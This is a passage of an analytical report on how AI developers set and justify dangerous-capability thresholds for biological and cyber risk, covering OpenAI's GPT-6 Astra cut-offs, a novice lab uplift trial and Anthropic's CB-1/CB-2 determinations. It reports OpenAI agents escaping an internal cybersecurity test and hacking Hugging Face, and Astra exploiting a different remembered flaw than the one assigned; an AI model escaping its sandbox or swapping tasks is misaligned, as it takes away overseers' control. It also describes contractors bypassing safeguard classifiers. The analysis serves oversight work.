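| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above their cut-offs. The tacit knowledge test is above its cut-off only because the company counts refusals as correct. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, plus 16 questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer. Counting all 16 as correct is generous, but Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 per cent. At that rate, it would have passed the cut-off if it had answered every question, unless the refused questions were much harder.

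ProtocolQA is the only test that points the other way, and it does so less clearly than the table suggests. If each question is an independent trial, the 95 per cent interval around the adjusted score runs from about 36 to 55, which just includes the cut-off of 54. (Astra's unadjusted score isn't a whole number of questions, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs, which would narrow the interval a little.)

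The cut-offs are uncertain too. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the third-best expert's score. If OpenAI drew its 12 at random from a larger population of experts, there was about a 7 per cent chance that all of them would score below that population's true 80th percentile. TroubleshootingBench also has three questions on each of 52 procedures, so its 156 questions provide less independent evidence than 156 unrelated ones would. Astra's adjusted score is high enough that neither problem changes the result on that test.

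OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high on them for the results to distinguish one model from another, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra's automated tests would provide only two scores, one above its cut-off and one below. OpenAI also considered expert red-teaming, external tests and earlier laboratory studies, and it acknowledges that further laboratory studies may eventually change its conclusion.

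A badly placed cut-off does limited harm here. OpenAI applies the High safeguards whether or not Astra can really help a novice, so the main harm from a false alarm is that legitimate biologists run into refusals. Calibration matters more when a company concludes that a model has *not* reached a threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra at the Critical level. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with suitable equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without human intervention. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

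Astra missed the cut-off on all four of the current Critical tests, in which a model predicts laboratory results, such as how small changes to a protein affect what it does. For three of the tests, OpenAI says setting a cut-off is "difficult" and calls its numbers preliminary. It chose those numbers after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used a statistical baseline. On the protein test, the cut-off is an R² of 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect predictions, and Astra reached 0.40. OpenAI doesn't report how much the experts disagreed, or why 0.60 is the point at which an expert could start to build something dangerous.

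Small errors in these cut-offs would probably not have changed the result. Astra came closest on a test about engineering the shells of a harmless virus, where it scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600 and did no better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A more serious concern is that the tests may not cover the whole threshold. All four concern biological prediction and design, and none measures whether a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known threat by itself, a task that would need little new design.

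SecureBio also tested Astra before release. A version trained not to refuse reached 83 per cent of the published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, compared with 69 per cent for its GPT-5.6 Sol counterpart. On another biology benchmark, Astra scored lower than Sol. OpenAI gives no cut-offs for these results, so they are hard to relate to either threshold.

The table below compares what OpenAI published at each step with the full calibration record. The middle column covers only the opening summary of the ChatGPT agent card, where OpenAI announced its determination. The detailed results come later in that card.

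| Item | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, opening summary, July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, biology chapter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Defined as a concept, with no numbers | No | Yes, for every High and Critical test |
| Reason for the cut-off | No | No | Expert performance for High; mostly expert opinion for Critical |
| Human baselines | No | No | Yes for High; none for Critical |
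| Elicitation effort | A general standard | No | Types of method, but not the amount of effort |
| Error margin | No | No | None stated beside the scores |
| Evidence that the score tracks the real task | Deep dives are supposed to supply it | No "definitive evidence" | Mentions laboratory studies without giving results |
| Date of the cut-off | "Pre-determined", with no date | No | No |

The Astra card is a big improvement on the framework alone, because a reader can redo some of the arithmetic and disagree with it. It mainly lacks evidence connecting a test score to what a person could do in a laboratory. The lack of dates also matters for the three new Critical tests, because their cut-offs appear in the same document as Astra's scores. OpenAI says it was working on replacements for its old tests before it began testing Astra, but it doesn't say when it settled on the cut-offs.

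### A framework with the scores written in

A company could publish its cut-offs in the framework itself, before the next model exists. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, shows what that might look like. The template has no official standing, and METR calls its example drafts "illustrative only" and not recommendations in *Published company policies*.

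Under METR's template, a developer lists public benchmarks and sets a cut-off score for each. A model that stays below every cut-off counts as safely behind the frontier. If it reaches even one, the developer must begin more thorough tests and prepare safeguards, with no holistic judgement at this stage. METR leaves the cut-offs blank but gives reference scores. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, for example, human experts score 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4 per cent. The template calls for cut-offs significantly below the scores of both human experts and the reference models.

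METR's cut-off is much lower than the 80th-percentile expert that OpenAI uses. It triggers further testing, so a false alarm takes up some staff time, whereas OpenAI uses its cut-off as evidence for a determination that can change how the company sells the model.

For more advanced models, METR has the developer publish two numbers for each dangerous capability. The "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. If a model scores between the two, it is uncertain whether it has the capability. This seems better than a single cut-off because it shows the public where the developer is unsure. If Egret's company had published 60 and 85, nobody would have expected a score of 74 to rule out the capability.

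Fixed scores go out of date. OpenAI may soon drop two of its four High tests, and a company that had written those tests into its policy would have to amend the policy. METR's template permits changes if a committee approves them at least two weeks beforehand and the developer publishes them. The template can't prevent a company from filling in the blanks with numbers that are far too high.

### How developers' frameworks compare

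In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, rated the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The scores here come from a later revision of the study.

The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and supported each score with a quotation and a written reason. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The table shows risk analysis separately because that area covers thresholds.

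| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. It would score only 39 per cent in risk analysis, the lowest of the four areas. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for stating thresholds as numbers. Stelling and colleagues also found no company that justified in advance why its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk tolerable. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for explaining its approach to elicitation, which is one item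 of the calibration record.

These scores are decent evidence that companies promise little that an outsider could hold them to, but almost no evidence about whether the companies' cut-offs are set at the right level. The researchers checked whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one, and they acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. They looked only at frameworks, so OpenAI got no credit for the cut-offs it publishes in system cards. They graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

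### What California requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The summaries can appear in a system card. Neither requirement mentions cut-off scores or calibration, so a company could probably comply by describing its methods in general terms and reporting that the model stayed below the threshold.

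The law allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's framework doesn't commit the company to explaining what it redacts.

The penalties may discourage developers from putting precise thresholds in their frameworks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law does not clearly define a violation. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to respond to "meaningful" assistance than a promise to respond to a score of 54. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep the numbers out of the framework and put them in the system card, which reports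 what the company has already done.

### Should cut-offs be public?

The best reason for secrecy is that some test material is dangerous. Good questions about where biological attacks fail, with their answers, would be useful to an attacker. Even a description of which obstacles matter most could help a little. But a developer can publish a cut-off without publishing the questions, as OpenAI did for Astra. That cut-off, 36.4, seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

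This argument works better for safeguards than for test scores. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers should describe their protective measures only as far as they can without weakening them. An attacker who knows exactly how a monitor works can try to avoid it. Publishing that a model scored 63 per cent on a biology exam mainly tells attackers that the model is good at biology, which they could easily find out by using it.

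Keeping a test's cut-off secret doesn't stop a company from gaming the test, because the company chose the number. It could still adjust its training to stay just under the line without making the model much safer, and secrecy would only hide the cut-off from outsiders who might notice. The test questions should stay private, because published copies might end up in training data. Ideally, an outside body that the developer can't influence would hold them.

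Publishing thresholds can also expose a company that later changes them. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Outsiders could see this only because xAI had published the draft. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but the episode shows why a developer might prefer never to publish a numerical threshold.

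Companies can reasonably withhold some elicitation methods as trade secrets, since the techniques that bring out a model's full ability in a test may also make it a better product. Publishing a cut-off score reveals very little about those techniques. A company could also describe its effort without revealing its methods, for instance by stating how many weeks its testers spent and how much the score rose in the final week. If the score was still rising when they stopped, readers would know to expect that a determined attacker could get more out of the model.

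Where information has to stay secret, an auditor could check the full record on the public's behalf, though auditors' reports can also be redacted. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside audits can provide accountability even where a company makes no firm public commitment. A developer could prove the date of a cut-off without an auditor by publishing a cryptographic hash on the day it sets the number. The hash is a short code computed from the file that records the cut-off, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the developer later released the file, anyone could confirm that the cut-off was older than the score.

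## Testing the biological weapons threshold when results are uncertain

Large developers' biological capability thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of the industry body's six members and found that they use slight variations on one core threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Developers can only test this indirectly, and the evidence so far hasn't settled whether the leading models have crossed the threshold.

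### How to measure uplift

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices finish a laboratory task using search engines and textbooks, and 15 out of 100 finish it when they also have a model. The absolute uplift is 5 percentage points, and the relative uplift is 1.5 times. The same relative uplift can correspond to very different absolute uplifts. A doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds one success per thousand attempts, while a doubling from 20 to 40 per cent adds two hundred.

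Neither number means much until the tester specifies who the users are, what they have to do, how much time and money they have, and which tools the comparison group gets. Anthropic's early 2025 threshold was unusually complete on these points. As the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, the threshold assumed attackers with funding and up to a year but no specialist training, and compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. It still depended on whether the model helped "significantly". The Forum acknowledges that this word is ambiguous, and that developers have to use their own judgement, making companies hard to compare.

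### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Knowledge questions are the easiest evidence to gather, since a developer can put them to every new model without recruiting anyone. They are better at ruling out a capability than at showing that a model has it. One reason is that specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some developers also set long automated tasks in which the model designs a whole process, but these don't involve a human user either.

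In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the quality of that help. They can spot errors that automated grading would miss. But specialists also supply knowledge that a novice lacks, so the model may seem more useful than it would be to a novice. There is usually no comparison group, so the method produces expert opinion about uplift rather than a measurement of it.

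Planning trials can add that comparison. Some participants write a plan with the model, others write one without it, and specialists grade the results. The grades show whether the model improves the written plans, but not whether a plan would work or whether the participant could carry it out.

In laboratory trials, people do the physical work on harmless stand-in tasks. Only these trials, of the methods discussed here, test tacit knowledge, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. They are slow and expensive, and even a good one leaves out much of a real attack, including how the attackers would get the materials.

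Developers can also learn from real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show that people attempt this misuse, but there is no control group, and the company only knows about the attempts it caught.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, although it concedes that nobody knows which combination is enough.

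### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

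The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, for the second group. All participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to work out a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

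The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing the middle three. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about two and a half.

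The secondary results lean towards some uplift. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The group with models also grew cells about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent chance that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but alternative versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

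Modest gains on each task could still compound, but the trial doesn't show this happening. If a model made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, it would make them almost three times as likely to complete all three. The trial's estimate for the three-task sequence, from the same statistical model, was only 1.32 times.

Participants often had trouble getting good help from the models. For the DNA task, models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Two in five people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and those who used models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial therefore measures what a novice with four hours of training can get out of a model, and a more skilled user might get more.

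The trial had other limits. It was easier than a real attack because participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. But participants had only 156 hours each, while the attacker Anthropic imagines has up to a year. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that sell these models, was one of two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind assessment left little room to shape the result.

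### Why the trial was too small

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the three tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected, and there were only nine successes in total.

For a rough idea of how many people a trial needs, let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it:

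people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power). For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per group, roughly four times the size of the actual trial. Even with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which checks only for an improvement, the trial would have needed about 250 people per group.

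The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at this base rate is nearly a doubling of the success rate. It could reliably detect only about a tripling. A doubling matters because, in the invented example used earlier to derive a capability threshold, with ten attempted attacks a year, doubling novices' success rate used up all the risk society was assumed to tolerate.

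The number of participants needed depends heavily on the base rate. If 18.8 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 90 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling. Future trials could use easier tasks or count progress through intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis. Both give more information per participant, but they are less direct measures of whether people can complete the full sequence. Detecting an uplift of 1.4 times in the full sequence at the observed base rate would take about 1,600 people per group.

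So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give this kind of novice a very large uplift, but it does little to rule out a smaller uplift that would still matter.

### The lack of laboratory evidence on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial using 2026 models. The AI developer Reflection describes its own laboratory trials as at an early stage in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It ran a small planning trial for its model Beam instead. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model, to draw up a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.

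Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but noted the small sample and a significant outlier, which are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either adds to ordinary search tools. At most, it can indicate whether releasing Beam increases the existing risk.

Trials lag behind model releases in medicine too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Hong and colleagues published faster, six months after their last session, but developers had released stronger models by then. A company that waited for a laboratory trial of each new model would often get the results after the next model was on sale.

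### CB-1, CB-2 and ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold covers weapons that already exist in some form. The definition doesn't name a baseline year.

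A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With the model, a well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists could do everything from design to dissemination. Footnotes specify that the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19 and that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. They also say that "a small number" means something like hundreds, and that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

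For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

### Anthropic's determinations since May 2025

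Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, the company had to show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed. The threshold here, CBRN-3, resembled CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold. That makes this a precautionary determination, like the one OpenAI made for ChatGPT agent two months later.

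The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives much more of the evidence. The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 is the version for general use, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 is for vetted users. In that card, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 and reports these automated tests:

| Test | Result Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
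| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designs that get past DNA suppliers' screening | 10 of 10 pathogens, for "low concern" | 2 of 10 |

Two results are above the mark and two are below. On the image questions, Anthropic sets the mark at the average expert's score, whereas OpenAI sets it at 31 per cent for the same test. On the first virology task, Mythos 5 scored lower than two earlier Claude models, which Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that skip steps the grading scheme rewards. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows that such a score tracks real capability only loosely.

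The tests did not decide the classification. Anthropic says that they lend "some support" to it, but that it would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It also cites strong red-teaming results and notes that it hadn't ruled out CB-1 for weaker models. In one of its planning trials, seven chemists with the model did better than three with only the internet. This result also supports the classification, though the control group was tiny.

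Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for later models. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In its September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used slightly firmer wording. It judged that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities and, with "some uncertainty", that it lacks CB-2 capabilities. No published laboratory trial explains the firmer wording, so it may just be a shorter way of stating the same judgement.

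### A close call on novel weapons

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 is below CB-2, but by a much narrower margin. The company placed the model "near the border" of the threshold, which it had reworded two weeks earlier, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design protection against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

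The exercise was too small to show whether that is true. All six pairs had the model, so there is no evidence that the specialists would have won without it. If the ranking had been luck, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five.

Anthropic had two other reasons to suspect that Mythos 5 was over the threshold. The model did better than earlier Claude models at predicting which variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly, and it handled misleading training data well. Red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

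However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It also showed poor judgement, carrying out plans after identifying flaws in them and failing to account for how errors build up over a long project. In a separate planning trial with five teams, every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic added that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and that getting the best science out of a model takes a lot of expertise. These are reasonable grounds to doubt that the model can stand in for a leading specialist throughout a project, which the threshold requires.

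Anthropic also lists its inability to check any of the designs in a laboratory among the limitations that count against CB-2. But an untested design may or may not work, so the missing test should make Anthropic less certain in both directions. It isn't evidence that the model is below the threshold. gentic.news argues more generally that the gap in measurement biases findings towards "not crossed". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the finding on Mythos 5.1, recommends new CB-2 tests developed with third parties, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

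Anthropic did not apply the same precaution to CB-2 as to CB-1. Under the May 2025 rule, a company that placed its model near the threshold would have struggled to show that the model was sufficiently below it. One possible reason is cost. The safeguards for CB-1 already existed, but for CB-2 Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that recommendation, but if it found that a model had reached CB-2, its Risk Reports would have to discuss whether the company meets it. Anthropic already concedes that a determined state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model.

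Anthropic still added new classifiers for advanced biology to Fable 5 and limited access to the unrestricted version. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. The determination therefore affected safeguards less than the two labels suggest.

### The biological chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again placed the company's models below CB-2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepted that its models may provide significant uplift to the groups CB-2 covers, but maintained that they don't meet the reworded threshold.

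The chapter also disclosed a serious safeguard failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so nobody was reviewing this traffic. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors had no screening that could have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers in the CB-1 threat model.

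When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. This is somewhat reassuring, but the review would have missed any misuse the model failed to flag.

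Contractors also exploited a flaw on the same platforms to get unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, Mythos 5's predecessor, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap had raised real-world risk, but thought similar problems elsewhere were now more likely. It revised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". For most of the first year after the precautionary decision, tens of thousands of people could use models without the main safeguard the decision was meant to put in place.

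### The argument for precautionary determinations

The case for treating a threshold as reached when tests can't rule it out has four premises:

1. A model that gives novices substantial uplift, released without strong safeguards, could contribute to an attack that kills a great many people.
2. The tests available at the time of release can't show that the model lacks this capability.
3. Wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe would do far more harm than wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous.
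4. The safeguards prevent enough of the expected harm to justify their cost.

If all four hold, the developer should apply the safeguards now and keep them until better evidence arrives.

Laboratory trials bear most directly on the second premise. About 95 per cent of the people with models in Hong and colleagues' trial failed, even with a laboratory and materials provided, so hands-on skill is still a large obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on that obstacle, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb. His case doesn't show how often novices would succeed with viruses, but he is closer to the attacker in the threat model than a student volunteer is. The trial also couldn't rule out a doubling of success, even for students using older models. The second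 premise therefore seems right for the current leading models.

Not every model needs ASL-3 safeguards, because one that fails basic questions about laboratory work can be ruled out as having reached the biological weapons threshold without extensive testing.

The third and fourth premises depend on a comparison of costs. A developer should apply the safeguards if the probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm they would prevent in that case, is greater than their cost. To use invented figures, suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year, including lost sales and blocked research, and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year if the model were dangerous. Precaution is then worthwhile if the probability is above 1 per cent. If the safeguards prevented only a tenth as much harm, because attackers often got around them or a company forgot to switch them on, the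 probability would have to be above 10 per cent. Failures like the eleven-month gap therefore affect the argument for precaution as well as the company's reputation.

Critics object that precaution does real harm to guard against a danger nobody has demonstrated. Fable 5, for example, launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it did this deliberately, because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Biologists are the most likely to be blocked, and some of them are working on vaccines and treatments, so the restrictions could lead to deaths as well as inconvenience.

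The decent replies to this objection support precaution in general more than they support blocking nearly everything. A blocked user of Anthropic's apps gets an answer from an older model instead of no answer, vetted researchers can apply for fuller access, and a company can loosen a filter later but can't undo an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that it favoured broad coverage to launch sooner, and it promised to make the classifiers more precise. A company that invokes the fourth premise should measure how much legitimate work it blocks and publish the figure.

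I think the objection that precaution makes thresholds uninformative is stronger.

 

If every leading model counts as CB-1 by default, the label no longer distinguishes models that probably help novices from models that only might, so outsiders learn little from hearing that a model has "reached" the threshold. Developers could fix much of this by reporting whether the threshold was shown to be reached, not ruled out, or ruled out, along with a rough probability. The safeguards would be the same for the first two outcomes, but readers would know which one applied.

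Precaution also gives a company less reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the June card, Anthropic says that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse this question in less detail because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. That makes sense for a single release, but over several years it could mean that nobody pays for the trials that would show whether the thresholds and their cut-off scores are in the right place. A developer could still profit from proving that a model is harmless and lifting the restrictions, but it is less likely to succeed as models improve.

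To detect a doubling, a trial on the same schedule as Hong and colleagues' would need about 640 people and take about 100,000 participant-hours in a laboratory. That is a lot for one company to fund for a model it will soon replace. Developers could share the cost, since they all need to know how test scores relate to what novices can do in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum has already helped to fund one such trial.

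## How OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It relied heavily on validation by demonstration, in which the model performs the feared action under test, so nobody has to infer the capability from an exam score. A tester can copy a widely used program into an isolated test environment, tell a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. Biological tests, by contrast, rely on indirect measures because nobody can let a novice build a weapon to find out whether a model helps.

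A model crosses OpenAI's highest cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions. It must be able to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

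One or two successful attacks might satisfy the second condition. The first requires more evidence, because whoever applies it must generalise from the targets tested to "many" others. The threshold doesn't specify how many targets count as "many" or how to determine whether a target is "hardened".

### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI first warned the public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August. The night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, a precautionary determination like the ones for biology. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

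OpenAI was also dealing with a break-in by its own agents, which in July had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. By then it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads, but smaller-scale training and testing continued.

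OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It had previously said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. In a post on 1 September, it firmly concluded that Astra had crossed it and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on who could use it for advanced security work.

### OpenAI's own evidence

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The scoring is fairly generous, since a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. OpenAI suspects contamination inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

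OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A model can't have memorised unpublished flaws, so finding these two is better evidence of skill than the perfect score on the public benchmark.

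The company ran several other automated tests. Its framework calls for cut-off scores, but the cyber chapter, unlike the biology chapter, doesn't give one for any of these tests, so a reader can't tell what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion.

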